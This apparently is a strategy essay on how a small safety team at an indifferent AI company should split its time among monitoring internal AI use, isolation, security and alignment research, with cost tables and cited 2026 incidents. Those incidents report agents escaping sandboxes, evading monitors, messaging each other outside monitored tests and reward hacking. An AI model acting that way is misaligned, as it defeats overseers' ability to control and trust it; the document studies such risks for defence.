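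OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is weaker than Astra. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and customers would get Astra with monitoring similar to what OpenAI used internally.

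Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had checked most only by sampling the records afterwards. During the pause, Anthropic built checks that can stop a run immediately and extended its review of records after runs end to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

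It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This was part of the effort that began in April, not a response to the July incidents. Product teams stopped developing most new features, some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work.

| What the company expanded | What it had before | What it did | How long it took |
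|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring | Monitors on coding agents and frontier training runs | Required them for all training and evaluations with tools, for its stronger models | At most 29 days after it linked its agents to the attack |
| OpenAI's isolation of research work | Test environments that relied on shared services | Moved each kind of work to stricter environments | Unfinished after 29 days |
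| Anthropic's monitoring | Review of coding agents and of sampled evaluation records | Added immediate checks and reviewed most internal agent use | At most 39 days after it began its search |
| Anthropic's general security | An existing security team and isolated environments | Moved about 150 engineers and paused most new features | About two to three months for most teams |

By their own accounts, both companies expanded their monitoring in four to six weeks, and both started with working monitors. Requiring monitoring is easier than making sure it works everywhere, but it still seems unlikely that either company could have done this in six weeks without existing monitors.

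OpenAI also had a safeguard that it hadn't used on the evaluations. Customers of its coding product can have a second model check risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments for OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Someone only had to decide to use it, although it would probably have interfered with what the evaluations were meant to measure. A safety team with little time should check the company's products for protections that its researchers have switched off. These may be the easiest measures to prepare, because somebody else has already built them and has a commercial reason to keep them working.

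### What the team should have ready

For a team of ten at an indifferent company, the review of internal AI use is the obvious candidate to prepare in advance. This is an inference from the harm that skipping it could cause and from what the two companies managed to expand. No author has ranked prepared measures for such a team.

The pilot should monitor real work, even if only a small amount, because invented examples won't reveal problems such as half the records being missing. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a good place to start, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was monitoring them fully. A team of ten can also try stricter monitoring of its own AI use, in which a suspicious action is blocked until somebody approves it. Colleagues outside the team wouldn't accept this now, but they might after an accident. Anthropic made a similar change in August.

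Next, the team needs to know how much compute it would take to monitor all of the company's internal AI use. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the AI use it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. If internal AI use takes a fifth of the company's compute, as in the earlier invented example, monitoring all of it at OpenAI's rate would take another 4% of the company's compute, which is more than anyone expects the ten-person team to get.

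| Team's share of the company's compute | Internal AI use it could monitor | Extra compute needed to monitor everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 25% | 3% |
| 3% | 75% | 1% |

The table assumes that the team spends all its compute on monitoring, so the real coverage would be lower. A method that only searches the records afterwards uses less compute and would cover more, and the pilot should show how much more. Either way, the team will know how much compute to ask for. A manager can agree to 3% more compute in a single meeting, but if the team still has to work out how much it needs, the pause may end before it has an answer.

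The estimate has to include the staff time needed to check alerts. OpenAI's monitors produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, many of them from deliberate tests. If each takes half an hour to check, that is about 100 hours a month, a bit more than half of one person's time. At Anthropic, a person had to judge every training environment that the automated review flagged, and by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. If a company buys ten times as much monitoring without adding reviewers, many of the extra alerts may go unread.

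The team should turn all this into a written request, preferably one page, that names the staff and compute it wants and the work it would do first. The request should also say what the company would have after two weeks, because OpenAI's pauses lasted about that long. A second page could list jobs that are easiest while training has stopped. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for roughly a month and asked the people responsible to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. A safety team that notes every doubtful environment it comes across would have such a list ready with almost no extra work.

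The request also needs a named person who can approve it, and the measure needs a named person who can act on its warnings. In June, OpenAI staff traced a warning to the right test and let the test continue. Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An indifferent company won't give ten safety researchers the power to pause its work in an ordinary month, but it might give one of its own managers that power for one dangerous kind of test.

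Finally, somebody has to keep the measure working as the models change. A monitor that worked well on the previous model may reveal much less about Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Tests also go out of date. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed, and it has since added tests for that behaviour.

Other people should also try to find faults in the measure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes when they published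 their findings on 22 October. A reasonable minimum for the team of ten is to repeat the pilot's tests for each new model, which might take one person a week.

If the team can't run even a pilot, it can keep complete records and search them later. OpenAI's investigators searched millions of past runs after the attack, and by October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

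### What money and compute can't speed up

Monitoring is relatively easy to expand because a company can run more copies of a monitor that already works. OpenAI promised significantly more compute for monitoring after the attack. Isolation took OpenAI longer over the same weeks because staff had to decide separately for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests were still waiting to move to stricter environments.

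In September a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused again. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing, and AI agents that searched them for ways out. The agents found some even after several months of work by a very well-funded company, and OpenAI says it fixed them.

Strong protection for model weights is harder still. The company has to reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, replace old systems, and change researchers' daily work. Anthropic's April effort included some of this work. If all 150 engineers stayed on it for two to three months, they put in 300 to 450 person-months, while a team of ten has 30 to 60 in total. The comparison is rough because much of the effort went to reliability and privacy, and because the figure excludes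 time from the security department and researchers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that many of its safety goals need large efforts across the company.

New hardware has a similar problem because it takes time to develop. The international agreement in *AI 2040* depends on devices that let countries check what happens in each other's data centres. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this technology will take one to two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars and that the devices would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Governments could find that money in a crisis, but it wouldn't make up for the lost time, so Kokotajlo wants companies to start developing the devices now.

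Ten people can't build either of these at small scale, because a partial version doesn't protect anything. They can do some of the preparation, such as listing who has access to the weights without needing it, or which old systems the security staff would most like to switch off. That might take a week or two, and the security department may already have the list. The team should spend most of its preparation time on work that more compute can expand.

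### Will can fall again before the work is done

The responses in 2026 were real, and OpenAI says its own caused great cost and delay to research. OpenAI also held back a model, not just training. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. But Anthropic had most of its higher-risk environments back in use by the end of August, and OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. Both companies say they put better safeguards in place first, which is a good reason to resume, but safety teams had only a short time to make requests.

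Formal commitments are a poor guide to what a company will do. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That same month, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat, and it paused other work in April and August. A company that has weakened its general promise to pause can still pause particular work when it has a specific reason, so its safety team is more likely to succeed if it asks for a limited pause with a clear end.

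Government pressure didn't settle the matter either. Lehane called for mandatory national rules on 9 September and said the policy window was open "for now". Twenty days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It might still help the ten if their company signed, because they could offer their pilot as a way to keep the promise. But the accord is unlikely to make an indifferent company do anything expensive. In Kingdon's terms, it could even help close the window if officials come to feel they have dealt with the problem.

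Another risk is that new resources go to whatever just went wrong. After the July attack, OpenAI and Anthropic understandably concentrated on testing hacking ability and keeping models off the internet. But Greenblatt and Larsen worry more about an AI corrupting its successor, which nobody had caught one doing. The ten could ask for monitoring that covers both the tests and the production of training data. Managers alarmed by escapes may approve both together, while a separate request about successors would probably fail.

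### If the leaders never change their minds

If a prepared measure is never expanded, it may protect nobody, and the team will have spent part of a very small budget on it. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* argues that only the safety techniques that companies deploy in time count. The 2026 responses offer little reassurance that an indifferent developer would expand a measure, because OpenAI and Anthropic had large safety staffs and leaders who said publicly that the danger was serious. An indifferent developer might react to its own incident by restricting information and telling the safety team to keep quiet.

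Another commenter in that discussion argued that the best plan can be one that helps in only a minority of possible futures, because plans differ so much in how useful they would be. *AI 2040* seems to follow similar reasoning, since it proposes a plan despite putting the chance of that plan or something like it at only 5–20%. That plan needs the American and Chinese governments to cooperate, while the ten only need a few managers to approve some compute. Getting that approval is surely more likely, though nobody has published an estimate.

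The objection is weaker against a pilot than against a plan on paper, because a pilot reduces some risk from the day it starts. If a team can monitor only 7.5% of internal AI use, it can choose the part where an undetected problem would do most harm. Preparing for expansion then takes only the extra work of making the pilot expandable. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the pilot takes six person-months and that estimating the full cost, writing the request and finding a decision-maker take one more. The team would want the pilot anyway, so it is risking only one person-month on a change of mind, and that month can be worth spending even if the change is fairly unlikely.

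If a measure does nothing until somebody expands it, the team has to weigh all the time it takes against the chance that nobody ever will. A detailed plan for a six-month pause could take two or three person-months and would be worthless at a company that never pauses. A one-page list of jobs for a two-week pause takes a few hours and seems a much better use of time.

Pilots also carry a risk that plans on paper don't, because managers may cite a pilot as proof that the company monitors its AI, and outsiders may believe them. OpenAI's March description of its monitoring of coding agents was accurate as far as anyone knows, but two months later its agents were sending each other messages in tests that the system didn't cover. The team can make this mistake less likely by putting the share of AI use it monitors at the top of every report, next to the cost of monitoring the rest.

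## Should the team do alignment research with only months left?

Alignment research aims to make an AI more trustworthy, whereas reviews, isolation checks and tests only limit the damage an untrustworthy one can do. Many of the ten probably trained for alignment research, which is a reason to be a bit suspicious when they conclude that they should do it.

### If the company won't stop

Greenblatt makes a detailed case for such work in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* As AI systems improve, a company that has people check every decision falls behind its rivals, so it leaves more decisions to the AI. Beyond some level of capability, control stops working too. If nobody can get more time by then, he thinks the best option left is probably to deliberately hand decisions over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, though he also thinks this would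 be hugely risky.

If he's right, protective work covers only a limited period. After that, the outcome depends on the AI systems in charge. They must not scheme, and they must also do well on work that nobody can check, such as aligning the next generation or judging when to slow down. An AI that isn't scheming but reasons badly about this work could still build a dangerous successor.

Greenblatt doesn't think the first such AI has to be perfect. He describes a "basin of good deference", which contains any AI that is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it builds are more so, without any of them taking over or causing a catastrophe. Successive AIs would keep improving in these respects if the first one starts inside the basin, and would get worse if it starts outside.

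This makes alignment research look more attractive to a small team. Ten people can't perfect an AI in three months, but they might improve it a little, and that could be enough if the AI was close to the basin's rim. If it was far outside, the same improvement would achieve almost nothing. Nobody knows where the rim is. Greenblatt is pretty confident that something like the basin exists, and worries more that it may be very hard to reach.

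Even an AI that starts inside needs time, because keeping each generation trustworthy takes research beyond what is needed to make it more capable. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of keeping later generations trustworthy if they had a small or moderate lead, such as one month. An indifferent company doesn't intend to spend a month this way. The AI might gain time in other ways, such as giving rivals better safety methods. But leaders who ignored ten employees can also ignore an AI that gives the same advice. They will probably let AI do the research well before they let it decide whether to slow down, and Greenblatt's figure is for AI systems that also make the strategic decisions. This objection is an inference, and Greenblatt doesn't discuss it.

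Timing is also a problem. The *AI 2040* roadmap warns that a Plan D team may have to wait for more capable AI before it can finish basic handoff research. The team can't learn much about how an AI handles difficult conceptual work until the AI is capable of such work. If the company doesn't pause development, the ten would get the AI they need to study just as it becomes dangerous, and perhaps only weeks before its successor arrives.

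### What three months of research usually buys

The first argument against doing alignment research is how long it takes. Rodriguez and Cox report that the decade of delay in *AI 2040* is partly meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, and a team with three months has a fortieth of that time.

Research is also uncertain, even when the researchers know the subject. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers for training away seven common faults in AI models. All the researchers had published on faults of this kind, and each had up to eight hours. For three of the seven faults, no idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The scoring was harsh, because an idea got zero if it failed to improve results on even one of several tests. Nobody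 could revise an idea after seeing its result, but a team with three months won't get many revisions either.

Alignment research also helps only if somebody uses the result. If two people spend three months on a training method and the colleagues who train the model decline to try it, the team has lost six person-months, about what it would take to start reviewing internal AI use. Unlike an alignment method, which is usually worthless when only a tenth finished, a review that covers a tenth of the AI's work can still catch something.

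### How far AI labour changes the sum

All this assumes that people do the research. The roadmap expects AI to make safety research about three times as fast on average, and one version of that estimate raises the AI research speed-up to the power 0.6:

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

A speed-up of 3 in AI research, where the roadmap's period starts, then gives about 1.9 in safety research, and 15, where it ends, gives about 5.1. If the AI research speed-up grows by a steady percentage each month, the safety speed-up averages about 3.3 over the whole period, which agrees well enough with the round figure of three. For ten people with three months, at a company with 1,000 researchers, the formula gives:

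| Speed-up of AI research | Speed-up of safety research | What the team's 30 person-months become | Team's share of the company's research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30 | 1% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 58 | 0.64% |
| 6.7 | 3.1 | 94 | 0.47% |
| 15 | 5.1 | 152 | 0.34% |

So the team gets up to five times as much done while its share of the company's work falls by two thirds. Greenblatt and Larsen expect safety research to lag because its problems are less well understood and its results are harder to check. They also think it gains relatively more from labour than from computing power, which should narrow the gap somewhat.

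The exponent of 0.6 is a judgement, as nobody has measured it. With an exponent of 0.4, a fifteenfold speed-up in AI research speeds up safety research only about threefold, and with 0.8 it does so nearly ninefold. The estimate also assumes that the AI isn't sabotaging the research, that somebody has worked on getting good safety research out of it, and that the team has the compute to run it. An indifferent company may not meet any of these conditions.

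An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Suppose half the time on a project goes to coding and experiments, which AI does ten times as fast, and the other half goes to deciding what to test and what the results mean, which AI doesn't speed up. The whole project then goes only 1.8 times as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on which parts of research AI can do, and two studies from the summer of 2026 give very different impressions of that.

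### Ten faults and a leaderboard

Anthropic had already published an encouraging result in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. AI agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they outperformed human researchers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark commented in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the only meaningful role left to people was proposing research directions, and that the real question was when machines could do this well too.

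Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, the agents tried to improve results on three to five tests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix much smaller models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, chose a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its score on a shared leaderboard and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed. For example, a method that raised a test result from 60% to 80% closed half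 the gap.

For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents hadn't seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which people had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Chen and colleagues don't treat these results as a direct comparison between agents and people, because the people had one attempt while the agents had roughly 150, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck.

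Mitigating a fault is also far from curing it. Chen and colleagues used two runs on the habit of agreeing with users to test which parts of their system mattered. The complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap in those runs.

In the result closest to a handoff, a weaker AI, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of a stronger one, Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% for alignment in Petri's audits, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Not all of the 65% can be credited to Sonnet 5's data, because the early version had already had some training with alignment-relevant data. Sonnet 5 was also working to raise the early version's score on the same kind of audit that produced the final figure.

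Still, this weakens the objection that nobody will adopt the team's research. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples, which a colleague can add to a training run much more easily than a new method. The small experiments are also cheap. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 in AI usage, plus the chips for training. Anthropic has published the software so others can use it on their own models.

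Anthropic also says it didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. If they don't, the work might not be worth doing at a company that never stops training. The blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

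### Two papers, both rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also used Opus 4.8, but gave it questions with no leaderboard. They took one central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when tabular data has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer hold.

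For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and a separate budget for chips. The original authors then graded its paper on the conference's six-point scale. One paper got a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial data and dropped them when the results looked poor. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent.

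Clark's question about research directions may therefore be the wrong one to watch. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment also had sensible ideas, but they seem to have lacked the judgement to tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good one, though Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about what was missing.

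Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will come soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in most of the same ways in a repeat of the second question, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. For the ten, it matters more that their company will have better models than these. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Opus 5, and the results could be quite different.

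### Why a high score may not carry over

The two studies tested different kinds of work, so their results don't contradict each other. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Its main concern is fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding how much a good score on an honesty test reveals about an AI's behaviour once it has real power, since nobody can safely give the AI that power to find out.

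Training can make this worse even if no AI is scheming. When people reward research that looks right to them, the AI learns to avoid the mistakes they notice and keeps making the ones they miss. Later experiments expose such errors in most fields, but in alignment the company may use the AI before anyone finds them, and the harm may be irreversible.

Individually sound results can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of passing an unsafe AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is one in a thousand. If the same AI ran all three studies and any mistaken assumption it made affected them all, the chance is one in ten, but the team would see the same three reassuring results.

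*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a more mundane problem, that people may run out of time to check AI research long before it becomes too difficult for them to understand. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, which would take one person about five months to read at half an hour each. Nobody had to read them all, because the leaderboard showed which few were worth reading. Conceptual research has no leaderboard, so the team must read everything or let another AI choose. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher who thinks staff have no choice but to ask one Astra to read what another produced.

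None of the ten faults was scheming, either. Optimizing for test results worked because the small models weren't trying to deceive their testers. With a scheming model, the same procedure might reward whichever training best taught the model to pass the tests. Greenblatt's essay on deference mostly assumes that somebody has dealt with scheming separately.

### This month's research and next year's

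Some alignment research can help within weeks. If a fault already has good tests, the team can run Anthropic's published software on it and offer the resulting data to the colleagues who train the model. This takes about three person-months, mostly for access and setup, by the earlier estimate for adopting an outside tool. Those colleagues will be most interested in faults that publicly embarrass the company, such as invented facts. Deception and power seeking matter more for a handoff, so the team should try to include them in the same batch.

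Agents need a test for a new fault before they can work on fixing it. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of the fault into a realistic test. The team's review of internal AI use would be a good source of examples. A crude test written by hand might take only a week or two.

The ten can also start on handoff research before the AI is good enough for a handoff. The roadmap proposes testing whether AI systems can rediscover unpublished results. Most safety researchers have answered a few questions without publishing the answers. The team could give each new model one of those questions, much as Kirgis and colleagues did, and have the person who knows the answer grade the result. At their prices, each question would cost about $3,000 and take a week, with perhaps two days of a person's time. Even if the company never plans a handoff, the grades would show which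 parts of its own work the team can leave to AI.

Other research needs a year or more, even with help from AI. This includes finding ways to supervise work that people can't judge, and testing whether good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe these as open problems, and say that considerable effort has so far brought minimal progress on training AI to do hard-to-judge tasks reliably. The experiments are also slow, because some faults may appear only when an AI works for days. A team that runs three-day experiments one after another gets 30 attempts in three months, while Chen and colleagues' agents made about 150 attempts in two days.

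After covering the review and the isolation checks, a team of ten with three months should probably spend perhaps four or five person-months on the short projects and leave the year-long problems to people outside the company. This ranking is an inference from the two studies and the likely effort involved. Greenblatt emphasizes the handoff, so he would presumably give alignment a bigger share.

The graded questions would also show when to change this division. If a new model answers several of them well enough that the grader would have been glad to publish the answers, AI can probably take over more of the judgement as well as the engineering. In the earlier example, AI did half of a project ten times as fast, which made the whole project 1.8 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the other half, the whole project would go 3.3 times as fast, and some research that now needs a year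 would take a few months.

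## How does the ranking change with the team's size, the time left and the company's position?

The time estimates so far are for ten people with three months. A bigger team, or one with more time, should divide its effort differently, because some tasks are only worth starting if the team can finish them. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

A task's value is the chance that the team completes it and the company keeps it, multiplied by the share of risk it removes:

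value = chance × share of risk removed

A prepared measure provides most of its benefit only if the company's leaders later agree to expand it, so we also multiply its value by q, the chance that they agree. The example sets q at 0.2. Risk here means the risk from this company's own AI, and one point is 1% of that risk.

| Task | Person-months | Chance | Share of risk | Value in points | Points per ten person-months |
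|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of internal AI use | 30 | 0.7 | 10% | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Adopted audit | 15 | 0.8 | 5% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Incident records | 10 | 0.9 | 2% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Prepared measure | 25 | 0.8 | 20% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Security for model weights | 50 | 0.3 | 10% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Original alignment research | 60 | 0.1 | 30% | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Nobody has measured any of these chances or shares. Most of the labor estimates are also several times higher than the earlier ones, because they cover full-scale versions of the tasks. For instance, a pilot of the review takes six to nine person-months, but the version here covers most of the company's AI use. We assume for now that a half-finished task is worth nothing and that the values of the tasks add up.

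### What the team loses by skipping a task

Twenty people with six months have 120 person-months. Their best choice is the review, the audit, the prepared measure and security, which together take all 120 and are worth 17.2 points.

This leaves out the incident records, although they give three times as many points per person-month as security. The team has 50 person-months left after the other three tasks. If it spent ten on the records, the remaining 40 wouldn't be enough for security or research. So it gives up 1.8 points from the records to get 3.0 from security.

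If the team skips the review, it loses less than the full 7.0 points, because it can use some of the freed time for the records. The audit, records, prepared measure and security are together worth 12.0, which is 5.2 less than the best set's 17.2. By the same calculation, the team loses 2.2 points if it skips the audit, 1.4 if it skips the prepared measure and 1.2 if it skips security. It loses nothing if it skips the records or the research, since neither was in the best set.

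*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that funders make this comparison before investing heavily in interpretability research. They should estimate how much safety it adds compared with other uses of the same resources, because it could take resources from safeguards that reduce risk sooner. A team of ten faces the same problem with every task on its list, and its members are probably most tempted to skip the comparison for the work they enjoy.

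The value lost by skipping a project is also how much the team can overestimate that project before the choice changes. The audit stays in the best set unless its value falls by more than 2.2 points, so the team doesn't need to know whether it's worth 4.0 or 3.0.

### From 30 person-months to 180

| Person-months | Example of a team | Best set | Points | Cost of skipping the review | q above which the prepared measure is in the best set |
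|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 people, 3 months | Review | 7.0 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 10 people, 6 months | Review, audit, records | 12.8 | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| 90 | 30 people, 3 months | Review, audit, records, prepared measure | 16.0 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 120 | 20 people, 6 months | Review, audit, prepared measure, security | 17.2 | 5.2 | 0.11 |
| 180 | 30 people, 6 months | Everything except the records | 20.2 | 5.2 | 0.11 |

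The review is in every best set, but the smallest team loses little by skipping it. With its 30 person-months, it could instead do the audit and the records, which would score 5.8 points. If asking for access and keeping allies happy takes a third of that time, the team has 20 person-months left. That isn't enough to finish the review, and the team does best with the audit alone.

A team of ten need not give up review, because in reality it can review the riskiest tenth of the company's AI use. The example drops review because it allows only a full review or none. Similarly, the team in the last row of the table drops the smallest task because the others add up to exactly 180 person-months, whereas real planners would trim the other tasks to make room for its ten person-months.

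Team size affects the ranking of the prepared measure more than that of any other task. The measure is worth 16 points times q. A team with 30 person-months would have to give up the review to make room for it, so 16q must exceed 7.0, which requires q to be above about 0.44. With 120 person-months, dropping the measure only makes room for the records, worth 1.8 points, so the measure stays in as long as q is above about 0.11. With 90, nothing else fits in the time that dropping it would free, so any q above zero is enough. A bigger team can therefore justify preparing for a less likely change of mind than a small one can, at least if the measure takes 25 person-months. A small team can still add the one-month written request to its pilot.

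### Months and people aren't interchangeable

Ten people with six months and twenty with three both have 60 person-months, but they shouldn't make quite the same choices.

Leaders are more likely to change their minds if they have more time. If they're equally likely to do so in any month, a 20% chance over six months is about 11% over three. The value of the prepared measure then falls from 3.2 points to 1.7, and the weeks the team needs to build it reduce that further. A team with three months should put less into it than a team with six, even if both have the same number of person-months.

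More people can speed up a task that divides easily. In theory, thirty people could finish the review in one month and ten people in three. If dangerous AI is three months away, the team of ten would have no time left to find out whether the review works. This is a better reason to start with a small pilot than any in the table.

Extra people often can't make up for a lack of time in original research. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040* as spending a cautious decade on solving alignment, so the example uses only a 10% chance of success for original research by a team with a few months. The choice is very sensitive to that number. At 15%, a team with 120 person-months would do slightly better, at 17.3 points, with the review, audit, records and research, dropping both the prepared measure and security. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within five percentage points, so the example can't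 settle whether Greenblatt is wrong to put so much weight on preparing the handoff.

The same uncertainty affects a company deciding how fast to go. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that divides a growing supply of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody knows how productive that research is. Research done later may be more productive, and its findings are less likely to be outdated by further development. That is a reason for a team with six months to leave most of its alignment research for the second half, but waiting doesn't help much if the team might not last that long.

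### When the values don't add up

One task can make another more valuable. Suppose good incident records convince managers that the danger is real, and so raise q from 0.2 to 0.3. The prepared measure is then worth 4.8 points instead of 3.2. Counting that gain, the records are worth 3.4 points for ten person-months. With 120 person-months, the best set becomes the review, audit, records and prepared measure, worth 17.6 points in total.

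The records have replaced security, although this set takes only 80 person-months and leaves 40 unused. Ten more person-months would let the team do all five tasks, for 20.6 points, so a team in this position should try hard to trim that much from the work. The switch is worthwhile once the records raise q above 0.275, so they don't need to be extremely persuasive.

Other tasks duplicate each other. The review removes 10% of the risk if it works, and the audit removes 5%. Together they remove 15% if they address unrelated risks, or 14.5% if each catches its share independently. But if the review would catch everything the audit catches, the two remove only 10%. The records replace the audit in the original 120-month set once the review duplicates slightly more than half of the audit's value.

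Alignment techniques can overlap too, and several that always fail together protect no better than one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as an AI that starts deceiving its developers early in training. The techniques that are easiest to adopt, including the usual training on human ratings, share almost all of these weaknesses because they rely on the same way of building models. The most expensive techniques avoid most of them. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

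But Dung and Mai also list a developer's unwillingness to pay for safety among the conditions that make techniques fail, and this unwillingness rules out those expensive techniques. An indifferent company will therefore tend to use several cheap methods that fail together. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers only techniques for making the AI itself safe. They leave out monitoring, but consider it a promising extra layer because it works so differently. This supports having the team of ten spend time on review even if the colleagues who train the model already use several alignment methods. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change, which is similar to having a prepared measure.

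Managers' goodwill toward the team is limited too, and the example ignores that. Each task may have an 80% chance of lasting if it's the team's only request, but a manager who has just agreed to three requests may well refuse the fourth.

### A careless leader or several careless rivals

The points so far concern the risk from one company. How much they matter to the rest of the world depends on that company's share of the total risk, which is why Shlegeris distinguishes between one irresponsible company with a clear lead and several irresponsible companies at about the same level. In *Ten people on the inside*, he thinks it pretty plausible that a clear leader would be this irresponsible, and very likely that at least some companies would be if many deployed powerful AI at the same time.

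For the second case, he advises insiders to prevent a catastrophe at their own company and leave public research to others. The example doesn't necessarily support this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies each account for a fifth of the world's risk. The review removes 7.0 points at one company, or 1.4 points of the world's risk. If all five companies used the original research, it would still remove 3.0 points. The research takes twice as many person-months as the review, so it would remove slightly more risk per person-month.

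Whether his advice is right depends on what happens to the research afterwards. If only two of the five companies use the research, its value falls to 1.2 points. If there's also an even chance that somebody elsewhere would have published the same thing, the team has contributed only 0.6. Nobody at another company can review this company's AI, so the review is still worth its full 1.4. His advice therefore looks right for most teams, though an insider with an unusual result that every rival could use at once should probably ignore his advice.

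When the leading company is irresponsible, nearly all the risk comes from that company, so outsiders do the most good by producing research it can adopt. In the example, suppose they publish a tool that halves the work needed for the review, from 30 person-months to 15. A team with 120 person-months gains 1.8 points because it can now do the records as well. A team with 30 gains 4.0 points, going from 7.0 to 11.0, because it can add the audit. Outsiders therefore help the smallest team most, provided they work on the task that takes up nearly all its time. The techniques that companies were shown to have borrowed from each other did not include such a tool.

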